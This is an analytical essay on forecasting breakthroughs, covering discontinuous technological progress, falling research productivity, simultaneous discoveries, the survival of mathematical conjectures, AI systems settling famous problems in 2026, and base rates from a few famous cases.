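- **The first version is usually poor.** The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first telegraph cable failed after three weeks, and the first non-stop flight ended in a crash landing.
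- **Progress then speeds up.** The brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years.
- **Smaller advances often come first, sometimes after a long period of stagnation.** Arc lamps and explosive flashes preceded the laser, and another effective drug for bacterial infections preceded penicillin.
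- **Experts disagree until the end.** Few of the people racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work.

Korzekwa estimates a roughly 50% chance that at least one of these patterns is mostly wrong, and he offers exceptions. The first nuclear weapon was immediately useful because fissile material was too scarce to use on crude trial devices. Computer chips improved at a steady pace through several changes in the underlying technology.

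The history of powered flight fits most of the list. The 1903 airplane had little practical use, the Wrights went from flights of under a minute to flights of over half an hour within two years, and Newcomb and Chanute disagreed about whether powered flight was possible. AlphaFold 2 fits less well, because its first public results were already good enough to help a laboratory solve a structure it had worked on for almost a decade. But AlphaFold 2 followed smaller advances, which came after about ten years of almost no progress on the hardest proteins.

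The third pattern would help forecasters most, because they could treat faster progress as a warning. But Korzekwa worked backwards from successes, so his examples don't show how often progress speeds up without leading to success. Fusion researchers improved the triple product more than a thousandfold between 1969 and 1978, and they still haven't built a power station.

### Do crude forerunners make progress gradual?

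Much of the interest in these cases comes from an argument about AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces it to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as farming and industry had. In 2021 Yudkowsky took up the question with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and much of their discussion was about other technologies.

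Christiano argues that before people build a very good version of something, they can usually build a slightly worse one. If that version is worth having, somebody will build it as soon as possible, and others will improve it. Where many people are already working to improve a metric, they have made the easy improvements, so one new idea seldom adds much. He therefore expects jumps mainly in things that few people are working on.

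On this view, the Wrights' first flight was a jump in something that few people were trying to improve. Far more people cared about the cost of travel per mile, which aircraft lowered only after decades of further investment.

Yudkowsky replies that a forerunner can contain 95% of the necessary ideas and have almost none of the effect. The Wright brothers' prototypes, for example, were not working airplanes that flew 80% slower. His other example is a nuclear reactor, in which neutrons from each fission can set off more fissions. The reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.999 more on average but grows exponentially at 1.001, although the two reactors are almost identical. He adds that once people know the outcome, they can always find something that rose smoothly beforehand, but they rarely use it to predict the outcome.

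The records give Christiano's explanation some support. Grace separated trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, from the rest. The 16 product-feature trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The *Great Eastern* fits Christiano's explanation well, since shipowners wanted profitable ships, not just large ones. But the researchers chose these trends partly because they looked sudden, and Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps as a question still to be checked.

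AlphaFold 2 is a good example for Yudkowsky's view. In 2020, it finished far ahead of the rest of the 97 groups in a contest with a public score. When he and Christiano discussed it, Christiano agreed that it probably counted as a large gain from a small amount of work, but he questioned how many people had seriously worked on the competing methods.

He also accepted that the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, had been a large gain. By his reading of the original results, it matched the translation quality of earlier networks with about a hundredth of the computing power for English to German, and about a tenth for English to French. He expected such gains to become rarer as more people worked on AI.

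Part of the disagreement is about when a goal counts as reached. If it counts as soon as something works at all, earlier attempts may give little warning. In laser fusion experiments, for example, the yield rose eightfold within months. A product that people will pay for usually follows a worse and more expensive version, so forecasters should expect more warning before competitive fusion power than before a particular experiment ignites.

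### Steady progress that costs more and more

All the jumps described so far are measured against time. Few of these records include the amount of work behind the progress, so most of them can't show whether it is smooth relative to effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured both progress and effort in several industries, and found that research effort had risen substantially while each researcher achieved less.

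They defined research productivity this way:

**Research productivity = yearly growth rate of the metric / number of researchers**

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of skilled workers. Its clearest case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, which is growth of 35% a year. According to the 2017 working paper of the same title, research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while that growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

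The size of the fall in research productivity depends on whose spending is counted. It ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold across different definitions of the industry, and is about 350-fold for Intel and AMD alone. Research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop yields. Across the American economy, it has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, while research effort has risen 23-fold.

Medicine shows a less regular pattern. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer rose considerably in the decade before 1985, then fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Ideas may therefore become easier to find before they become harder to find. However, papers are a doubtful measure of effort, because researchers can publish more of them without doing more work. The Incidental Economist's *Are scientific advances getting harder to achieve?*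 adds that American regulators approve a roughly constant number of new drugs, although many more people now do drug research.

These results are close to what the effort-based rules imply. Suppose a metric grows as a power of total effort, z, so that every doubling of effort multiplies it by the same amount:

**Metric = constant × z^β**

Its yearly growth rate is then β times the year's effort divided by z. Dividing by the year's effort leaves:

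**Research productivity = β / z**

This has the same form as the Pareto hazard, α/z. In both cases, each additional unit of work achieves less as the total grows, but each doubling of the total achieves as much as the previous doubling.

For chips, effort doubled about every ten years and transistor counts about every two, so each doubling of effort brought roughly five doublings of the count. This assumes that effort was already growing at the same rate before 1971, so that total effort doubled as often as yearly effort. If companies had kept their yearly effort at the 1971 level, the count would have doubled about 10 times by 2014 under the same rule, instead of 21. Smooth progress over time therefore depended on companies spending more every year.

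The chip record is consistent with the rule but isn't a strong test of it, because any two quantities that grow exponentially are related by a power law. The figures also describe metrics with no set endpoint. They show that steady progress on a metric becomes more expensive, but not whether a yes-or-no goal can be reached at a predictable cost.

### Objections to the productivity figures

Some critics reject the definition. An OECD essay on the dispute uses American corn as an example. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year. As yields grew from about 100 bushels to about 150, that annual gain fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas became harder to find, but someone who measures the gain in bushels would disagree.

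Bloom and colleagues concede part of this point, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" For a forecaster, the right definition depends on the goal. Extending the straight line can show when yields will reach 200 bushels per acre, but doubling yields every 50 years will take ever more research.

Another problem is that research adds to a stock of knowledge that pays off over a long period. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, therefore object to dividing each year's growth by the number of researchers that year. Suppose results take ten years to arrive and the number of researchers doubles every ten years. Half as many researchers as today produced this year's growth, so true productivity is twice the reported figure. But if the delay and the growth rate of research effort stay constant, true productivity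 falls at the same rate as the reported figure. The objection matters more when the growth of research effort has sped up or slowed down.

Researchers may also duplicate each other's work more as their numbers grow. If the output of ideas rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, the 18-fold increase in chip research would count as about a fourfold one. Research productivity would still have fallen, but by much less.

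A different explanation for slow economic growth is that companies fail to use good ideas. An article in Asterisk argues that researchers still produce valuable innovations at historical rates, but that markets have become worse at turning them into productivity. This could explain part of the 41-fold fall for the whole economy, but it is less convincing for chips, because transistor counts measure the technology directly.

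The chip result is stronger because chip research presumably received a lot of help from other fields and its productivity still fell. When materials scientists discover something that chip makers can use for free, measured productivity in chip research goes up.

### Does knowledge grow in a straight line?

Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, tried to measure the growth of knowledge across all of science. They analyzed 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million patents from 1976 to 2020. Their index treats each paper as a belief and each citation as a link to the belief it builds on, and measures how much these links reduce the disorder in the collection. The number of publications grew exponentially, but the index rose almost linearly.

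If the number of papers doubles at regular intervals and knowledge rises by the same amount in each interval, each doubling of papers adds the same amount of knowledge. Cotton-Barratt predicted this kind of progress for fields made up of many problems.

But the result may partly reflect how the index is calculated. It is the difference between two entropies, which are logarithmic measures of disorder. Such entropies tend to grow with the logarithm of a network's size, and the logarithm of something that grows exponentially is a straight line. An index like this could therefore rise steadily even if the growth of real understanding were slowing down or speeding up. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the index is new and not yet widely accepted, and that it does not account for the papers' content.

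Their findings on single fields are more relevant to sudden progress. Within many of the 19 disciplines and 292 narrower subjects they studied, the line changes slope at certain points. These changes were more likely when the field had recently produced a highly disruptive paper, meaning one that later researchers cite without citing the work it built on. The number of publications did not change noticeably at those points. If the index measures anything real, knowledge in some fields began to grow faster without a matching increase in publications.

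### When several people find the same thing

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus, the telephone and natural selection, that two or more people had made independently, often within a few years of each other. Such close timing would be unusual if success came from a rare idea that could occur to anyone at any time. They argued that once the necessary knowledge exists, somebody will take the next step.

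When two people independently solve a problem within two years of each other, it becomes much more likely that some change made the problem easier for everyone at about the same time. Suppose independent solutions arrive at random, at an average rate of one per century. After the first solution, the chance of another within two years is 2%. If a new tool raises the rate to one every two years, that chance becomes 63%, about 30 times as high.

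The study of sunspots is a clear example. The telescope appeared in 1608, and by 1612 four observers in different countries had independently used one to study sunspots. All four were capable astronomers, but the telescope's arrival explains the timing of their work.

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in the 1960s that the list groups together inventions that share a name but work differently. The list also leaves out discoveries that only one person made, so it can't show what share of discoveries are multiple.

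Chance alone can also produce many duplicate discoveries. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. On average, nobody reaches for 368 of the apples, one person reaches for each of another 368, and two or more people reach for each of the remaining 264. So 42% of the apples that anyone reaches for are picked by more than one person. Even if many discoveries are made more than once, there may therefore be many others that nobody makes.

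Price's example explains duplicates but not their timing. The gaps between duplicates may be short because publication stops the search. Once someone announces a result, others give up or build on it, so a person who would have found it independently 20 years later never appears on any list of duplicates. The sociologist Robert Merton drew the opposite lesson from this in 1961, suggesting that many discoveries made by one person would have been made by several if publication had not stopped the others.

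Rivals who were already close to a result when it was announced are better evidence than those who caught up later, because publication had not yet affected their work. By their own estimates, several other groups were within about a year of a proof when the four-color theorem was proved in 1976. In protein prediction, Jinbo Xu's group and DeepMind independently developed distance prediction at about the same time. Powered flight looks different, because no European machine stayed up for a minute until nearly four years after the Wrights' did. New computers and growing sequence databases helped every group in the first two fields at once, but nobody else had the Wrights' method of control.

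A new tool can lead several groups to succeed at about the same time, but so can a prize, an earlier discovery or a rapid increase in the number of researchers. The Daily Mail's prize for crossing the Atlantic drew many competitors as soon as the First World War ended. If the cause is an increase in researchers, near-simultaneous success is consistent with a smooth relationship between effort and progress. It counts against explanations that rely on a lone genius, but it doesn't show that effort is a bad measure.

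### How often are new tools behind discoveries?

Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics, has studied this question using major discoveries, including all those that won science Nobel Prizes. In *Redefining the scientific method* (2024), he argues that they all required sophisticated methods or instruments, such as statistical techniques, X-ray methods or particle accelerators. By contrast, about a quarter of the discoveries since 1900 did not follow the textbook scientific method of combining observation, experiment and hypothesis testing.

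This is good evidence that tools are necessary, but weaker evidence that they determine when a discovery happens, because almost all modern scientists use sophisticated instruments, including those who discover nothing important. To show that tools set the timing, we would also need to know how soon discoveries follow a new instrument and how many instruments led to no major discovery.

Light engines were available about a decade before anyone flew, because an idea was still missing. Appel and Haken already had their method, so they finished their proof within months of getting a powerful new computer. A forecaster who sees a new tool arrive should therefore ask whether people already know what to do with it.

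## How long do mathematical conjectures last, and what did AI change in 2026?

Mathematical conjectures, statements that people believe but haven't proved, allow a rough test of the Pareto distribution that Fallenstein and Mennen proposed for difficulty. Before AI could solve well-known conjectures, two groups recorded how long conjectures had stayed open. In both collections, a famous conjecture had at most about a 1% chance of being settled in any year, however old it was. In the second half of 2026, AI systems settled famous problems dozens of times faster.

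### Two datasets from before AI

In a 2010 New Scientist article, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland gave P versus NP a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Arbesman and Courtland based their estimate on how long 18 other problems had taken to solve. Counting only solved problems underestimates how long problems last, because those that last longest are often still open.

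Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied open conjectures as well as settled ones. They started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and found usable dates for 144, of which 60 had been settled by January 2012. They could not reject the simplest model, in which every open conjecture has the same 1% chance of being settled each year. Under this model, the average wait would be 100 years, and half of all conjectures would be settled within 69 years.

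AI Impacts found a slower rate. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the group collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Only a minimum duration is known for conjectures that are still open, so the group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method for such *censored* data. For example, if 50 conjectures have stayed open for 80 years and mathematicians settle one of them in the next year, the estimated share still open falls by a fiftieth of its value. The resulting curve closely fits an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, which means an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being settled each year.

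The two studies aren't independent, since both rely on Wikipedia and share its gaps. Wikipedia may omit old unsolved conjectures that people have forgotten, which would make the hazard look too high. It may also omit conjectures that somebody proved within a few years, which would make the hazard look too low.

Hisano and Sornette found signs of such gaps. The number of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year, so few are old enough to have waited very long, and long waits should be rare. But their data contained too many long waits compared with medium ones. They concluded that many conjectures with waits of a few years to a few decades were probably missing. When they dropped every wait shorter than 20 years, the data fitted much better.

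They also tried three other distributions, one with a power-law tail, and none fitted significantly better or worse than the exponential. Their main conclusion was that growth in the number of mathematicians hides the true distribution, and that there is too little data to recover it.

They nevertheless gave P versus NP a 41% chance of being solved by 2024. They say this allows for the growing number of mathematicians, but it equals the chance that a constant 1% hazard gives over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem:

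**1 − e^(−0.01 × 53) = 41%**

By 2012, P versus NP had already been open for 41 of those years. Under the same model, it had only an 11% chance of being solved in the remaining 12, and it is still open.

### From years to effort

A constant hazard per year seems to contradict the Pareto form, under which the hazard per unit of effort falls as effort accumulates. The two agree if effort grows exponentially. Let z be the total effort so far and g its yearly growth rate, so that people add g × z in a year. Under a Pareto distribution with exponent a, each unit of effort has an a/z chance of success:

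**Hazard per year = (a / z) × (g × z) = a × g**

Each unit of work achieves less than the one before, but mathematicians do more work every year, and the two effects cancel.

Hisano and Sornette used world population as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians, and it also grew by about 2% a year. With a growth rate of g = 2%, the exponent a is about 0.3 for the AI Impacts data and 0.5 for Hisano and Sornette's data. The chance of success in the next doubling of effort is 1 − 2^(−a), which is about 19% for the AI Impacts data and 29% for Hisano and Sornette's. At that growth rate, a doubling takes 35 years.

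These chances are higher than the 10% per doubling used for the earlier cases, but they assume a growth rate for effort that is probably too low. Hisano and Sornette say population growth likely understates growth in the number of mathematicians. If effort grew by 4% a year, the exponents would fall to about 0.15 and 0.25, and the chances per doubling to 10% and 16%.

The calculation also treats all earlier mathematics as effort on each conjecture. If effort counts only from the day someone poses the conjecture, then at 2% growth the yearly hazard is about 5.5 times its long-run level after ten years and still 1.6 times that level after 50. This version predicts many quick proofs, but Wikipedia is most likely to omit those cases, so the data can't rule this version out.

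A simpler explanation, without a Pareto distribution, is that the number of conjectures grew as fast as the number of mathematicians, so each conjecture may have received about the same amount of work every year. A constant yearly hazard would then mean that each unit of work had the same chance of success, however much work came before. Deciding between the two explanations would require data on how much work went into individual conjectures, which neither dataset includes.

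### What METR counted in August 2026

*How much has discovery accelerated?*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, looked for signs that AI had affected the rate of public discoveries. It used lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance, so nobody could choose the problems after seeing the answers.

| List | Problems | Settled by August 2026 | Settled with AI |
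|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems (1900) | 28, counting parts separately | 12 | 0 |
| Smale's problems (1998) | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The Open Problems Project (computational geometry) | 78 | 17 | 0 |
| Ben Green's open problems (since 2018) | 101 | 13 by the end of 2025, then 2 more and half of another | 1, and half of another |

The AI result from Smale's list was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about polynomial equations. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI model, Claude. METR called the counts weak evidence of acceleration, and most of the lists are too short to show a change of pace.

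Green's list is a useful check on the older datasets. Mathematicians settled 13 of its 101 problems from 2019 to 2025, a hazard of about 2% a year. That is two to three times the rate for the Wikipedia conjectures, and with 2% growth in effort it implies an exponent of about 1. The list probably contains more approachable problems, because Green drew it up as a working list for active researchers. The estimated exponent therefore depends heavily on who chose the problems.

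A much longer list records the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. METR found that the rate of solutions rose in 2024 and again in 2026, and had no good explanation for the first rise. It may have happened because more people were looking at the problems. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Thomas Bloom had put them on a website whose audience was growing. Between January 2024 and August 2025, the site changed 111 problems from open to solved. Some had been solved years earlier, so the listed date can be much later than the date of the proof.

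Outside mathematics, results varied by field. Reports of software security flaws rose sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39.

By contrast, METR saw no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish kept improving by about 50 rating points a year. An AI system cut the record time for training a small image classifier by about 23%, but earlier gains had been as large. The best bound on the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices hadn't improved since 2024. METR warned that AI companies may be finding better algorithms and keeping them private.

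### What changed after August

Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in early August, a few days after the AI company OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One of the ten was a problem he hadn't necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. But he reasoned that if AI were better than people at every part of mathematics, its speed would have produced "much more of a flood of results". He also noticed that nearly all the famous problems AI had solved had been settled by counterexamples, although he doubted this explained what AI was good at.

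On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). On October 6, it released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of these problems and proved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the predominance of counterexamples that Gowers noticed in August did not last.

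Of the October results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 more within a day.

One of the October papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeros of a function that determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that they are all on its center line. For 167 years mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edges. OpenAI's model excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without also proving the full hypothesis.

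The full proof followed 45 days later, on November 20, when Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that it would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told Golden that the computer checks proofs far more strictly than he does, but that he did not yet understand why this one works.

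The width of the zero-free strip is an obvious measure of progress on the hypothesis. It was zero until October 2026, so forecasters had no trend from which to predict a date. The October result did warn them, but only six weeks ahead.

METR's table is therefore out of date. Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are on both Smale's list and the Millennium list, and the Riemann hypothesis is also on Hilbert's. AI has now helped solve at least two of the seven Millennium problems, and people working without it solved one.

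*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), the broadest count so far, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December, 32 of the top 100 were resolved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

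An advantage of ranking by mentions is that the papers predate the solutions. But this ranking favors famous problems, which AI companies have good reasons to target, so the rate for obscure problems could be quite different.

### How much ordinary effort would that have taken?

In the older datasets, mathematicians settled 0.6% to 1% of the remaining open problems each year. At those rates, settling 32% of a set would take about 39 to 65 years. By AI Impacts' measure, the six-month jump was therefore worth roughly 40 to 65 years of earlier progress, well short of the century that AI Impacts requires for a large discontinuity. Djbinder's own history supports the older rates, since fewer than 32 of the 100 listed problems were solved in 34 years, or less than one a year.

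The fitted Pareto model can express the same result in effort. If total effort grows by a factor of m, the share of problems still open falls to m^(−a). For that share to be 68%:

**m = 0.68^(−1/a)**

With 2% growth in effort, the exponents of 0.5 and 0.3 give multiples of about 2 and 4. With 4% growth, they give about 5 and 14. So under this model, the six months must have contained about 2 to 14 times as much mathematical work as people had done in all of history before then.

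This is an illustration rather than an estimate, and it depends on several assumptions:

- The hazard falls with total effort, as a Pareto distribution requires. If each unit of work always had the same chance, the multiple would be different.
- The 100 most-discussed problems are about as hard as the conjectures on Wikipedia.
- Effort on all of them grew by the same factor, although companies may have concentrated on a few.
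- An hour of AI work and an hour of human work can be added together.
- All 100 problems were open when the six months began. If 30 had already been solved, the share would be 46% and the multiples at 2% growth would be about 3 and 8.

The exponents are also fitted to data that can't distinguish a Pareto distribution from the alternatives. The comparison in years is more reliable because it uses only the yearly hazard and doesn't require guessing how fast effort grew.

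### More effort or a new tool?

One way to decide is to look at the cost. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's October results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole exercise cost $400,000 to $4 million, or 4 to 40 researcher-years at $100,000 each. That is a tiny fraction of what it would take to double the work mathematicians have done over several centuries.

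A few results cost more. For example, the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, so Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more computing. The total also leaves out the cost of training the model, which was probably far higher. But companies train these models for many purposes, so counting the full training cost as effort on open conjectures would be like counting the whole protein archive as effort on structure prediction.

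Still, some of the results look like what a very large number of extra mathematicians would produce. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Proofs and Prompts' collection of responses to the October release, Roman Sauer reported that OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both used an unusual technique he had used in his own papers. According to its write-up, the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis mainly made two existing methods compatible. A person could have tried either combination, but few people know enough of mathematics to think of it, and nobody has time to try every such combination.

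Others see more than recombination. In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) says the systems he has worked with already produce beautiful new ideas and do much more than fast calculation. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) refers to the "clever new ideas" in all 372 results. It's hard to tell whether the model found these ideas through insight or by making many attempts, because OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

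The unevenness across fields favors the new-tool explanation, because ordinary extra work should help chess programs and matrix multiplication as well as conjectures. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, lists three features that make mathematics unusually suitable for AI: people agree on what counts as a correct proof, finding one needs no physical experiment, and much of the relevant literature is digital. He adds that AI companies invested heavily in mathematics because of these features. METR also suggests that some fields may have sped up because people spent more on them, so extra effort could still explain part of the unevenness.

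The algorithm records may also miss theoretical advances that a speed test would not detect. For example, the October release included a method for computing Fourier transforms, a basic operation in signal processing, in slightly fewer steps than the standard n log n. The saving is so small that Aaronson does not expect anyone to use it soon.

The timing, like the unevenness, fits the outside-tool model. In that model, several groups should make rapid progress soon after a tool arrives, as they did in 1976, when computers had become fast enough for the four-color proof. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century, in unrelated fields and within a few months. Users often needed little expertise. Almost all of the October results came from one AI agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More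 Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

AI is therefore best treated as a new tool that also makes it very easy to put more work into a problem. If so, a century of failed human attempts is weak evidence about how long a problem will stay unsolved once AI is applied to it, just as earlier failures to prove the four-color theorem were weak evidence about how long it would stay unproved once computers were used.

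### The problems that still resist

Before 2026, mathematicians could often judge which problems in their field were within reach. Tao (2026), a Fields Medalist, wrote in September that AI tools have "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas. Problems that used to differ greatly in difficulty are now about equally easy to solve. The line between problems AI can and can't solve is also unclear, partly because the technology changes so quickly.

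In October, Tao said that most problems at the frontier were still unsolved, even with massive computation. Some forecasts were much too optimistic. In August, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki expected AI to solve about 99% of current questions by the end of 2026, but djbinder's count in December was 32 solved out of 100.

Many important problems also remain open. OpenAI's October release resolved up to 90 of the problems then in the top 500 on ProofAtlas, a website that uses AI models to rank open problems by importance. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) still lists 238 problems as open and another 243 as open with some special cases solved.

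But Tao warns that good problems, the ones whose solutions teach people something, are being used up like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent another open question, such as the value of a very distant digit of pi, but most are not worth answering. The problems that survive 2026 will also be harder on average, because easier ones tend to be solved first, as Ord describes. So the next six months could bring fewer famous solutions even if the models improve.

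Failed attempts would show how hard the remaining problems are, but Tao complains that AI companies refuse to disclose them. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether a serious attempt at a problem has failed or nobody has tried it. OpenAI's October release gave a rare overall figure, reporting results on 372 of about 4,000 problems (9%) and full solutions to about 6%. An earlier announcement had reported a rate of 45%. Forecasters who knew which 3,600 problems had produced nothing could lower their estimate of each one's chance of being solved.

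## Can a few famous cases give a base rate?

A *base rate* is how often people succeeded in a set of similar past cases, called a *reference class*. If the failures are missing from the set, the rate is too high. OpenAI's figure of 372 results from about 4,000 problems is useful because the 4,000 include the failures. Flight, protein structure prediction, the four-color theorem, fusion and cancer don't come from a complete list, so a rate based on them could be too high or too low.

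### Why the five cases are not a fair sample

People remember goals that make a good story, so a set of famous cases tends to leave out quick successes and goals that everybody quietly abandoned. Wikipedia's list of conjectures has the same gaps. These gaps bias the base rate in opposite directions, but nobody knows how large either bias is.

Suppose people have a 1% chance of reaching any given goal each year, so the average wait is 100 years. If goals become famous only after 40 years of failure, the average wait for famous goals is 140 years, because each still has an average of 100 years to go when it becomes famous.

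The label "receding" is also misleading, because it partly means that a goal has not been reached yet. Flight would have been called receding in 1900, and protein structure prediction in 2010, but people reached both goals within about a decade. Fusion and cancer may differ fundamentally from the other three, or they may be at an earlier stage.

Historians also choose start dates after the outcome is known. Cayley's 1799 sketch is a natural place to start the history of flight because it showed the fixed wings and separate source of thrust that successful airplanes turned out to have. If a machine with flapping wings had flown first, the history might start with someone else.

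### A rate from five cases

Flight took 104 years from Cayley's sketch, protein structure prediction took 48 from Anfinsen's Nobel lecture in 1972, and the four-color theorem took 124 from Guthrie's question. The average is 92 years, but it leaves out the two unsolved cases, fusion (open for 75 years, since 1951) and cancer (open for 55, since 1971).

Suppose all five goals have the same constant chance of success, λ, per year. The probability of reaching a goal after exactly t years is then proportional to λe^(−λt), and the probability that it is still open after t years is e^(−λt). Multiplying the five terms together gives:

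**Likelihood = λ³ × e^(−406λ)**

The 406 is the total number of years people have spent on all five goals. The likelihood is highest when λ = 3/406, or one success per 135 years. Adding the open goals therefore makes the estimated wait almost half as long again. Other reasonable choices change it further:

| How the cases are counted | Successes | Total years | Years per success |
|---|---|---|---|
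| Successes only | 3 | 276 | 92 |
| All five goals | 3 | 406 | 135 |
| Flight starts in 1891, with Lilienthal's glides | 3 | 314 | 105 |
| Fusion counts as reached in 2022, with a laser gain above 1 | 4 | 402 | 100 |
| The four-color theorem needs a proof without a computer | 2 | 456 | 228 |
| The first 40 years of each goal are ignored | 3 | 206 | 69 |

The last row corrects for the fact that these goals were chosen for being famous. If a goal had to go unmet for 40 years to get on the list, it could not have been reached in those years, so they provide no evidence about the rate of success.

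The estimate also depends on when it is calculated. In 2010 the same five goals had produced two successes in 364 years, or one every 182 years. Ten years later a single success, AlphaFold 2, had shortened the estimated wait by about a quarter.

Even if the five goals were a random sample and everyone agreed on the dates, three successes would be too few to estimate the rate precisely. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from one success per 46 years to one per 656. At those rates, a goal that is still open has a 1.5% to 19% chance of being reached in the next ten years. Getting the rate to within about 20% would take roughly 100 successes. Five cases are also too few to show whether the chance of success stays constant or falls as failures accumulate, which matters a great deal for a goal that is already old. Collecting 100 famous successes would make the estimate precise, but it still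 wouldn't be the rate for technical goals in general, because the abandoned ones would be missing.

### Davidson's eleven successes

To estimate how hard AGI might be, Davidson used several reference classes. The one he considered most relevant was ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He reported 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. His supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists ten developments. Splitting the one on genetics in two gives 11 durations with the same median and a mean of 78 years:

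| Development | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 1930, strong nuclear force unknown | 1945, atomic bomb | 15 |
| Genetics | 1927, role of DNA unknown | 1957, links between DNA, RNA and proteins understood | 30 |
| Antibiotics | 1900, mostly folk remedies | 1962, most of today's antibiotic classes in use | 62 |
| Flight | 1900, no controlled airplane | 1969, Moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
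| Computing | 1945, first general-purpose digital computer | 2015, over 3 billion internet users | 70 |
| Physics | 1895, electron unknown | 1970, standard model of particles and forces | 75 |
| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
| Chemistry | 1789, Lavoisier's definition of an element | 1871, periodic table | 82 |
| Genetic engineering | 1927, role of DNA unknown | 2020, fast sequencing and gene editing | 93 |
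| Solar power | 1881, first solar panel | 2017, 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 |
| Steam power | 1712, first commercial engine | 1860, 80% of US power | 148 |

Few of these were goals anyone stated in advance. Nobody in 1895 was trying to build the standard model, and the makers of the first steam engine weren't aiming for 80% of American power. In four cases (computing, electrification, solar and steam) the technology already existed at the start, so the duration measures how long it took to spread. Dropping those four lowers the median only to 69 years, so including them affects what the median means more than its size.

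The list's lack of open or abandoned projects matters more, because it means the average corresponds to the 92 years in the five-case calculation rather than the 135. Davidson knew this and divided his conservative estimate by three to compensate, which put the chance of success in the first year of research at 1 in 300. His rule lowers the yearly chance slightly after each year without success, so the chance of success within 100 years comes to 25%. His optimistic estimate for the first year was 1 in 50.

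The 11 successes took 860 years in total. Lowering the rate by a factor of three would be justified if there were also 1,720 years of failed work, equivalent to 22 failed projects of average length, or two for every success. The true number of failures could easily be higher. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg notes in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* that innovating firms have historically failed at high rates. If nine out of ten ambitious research efforts fail after a similar length of time, the right factor is ten.

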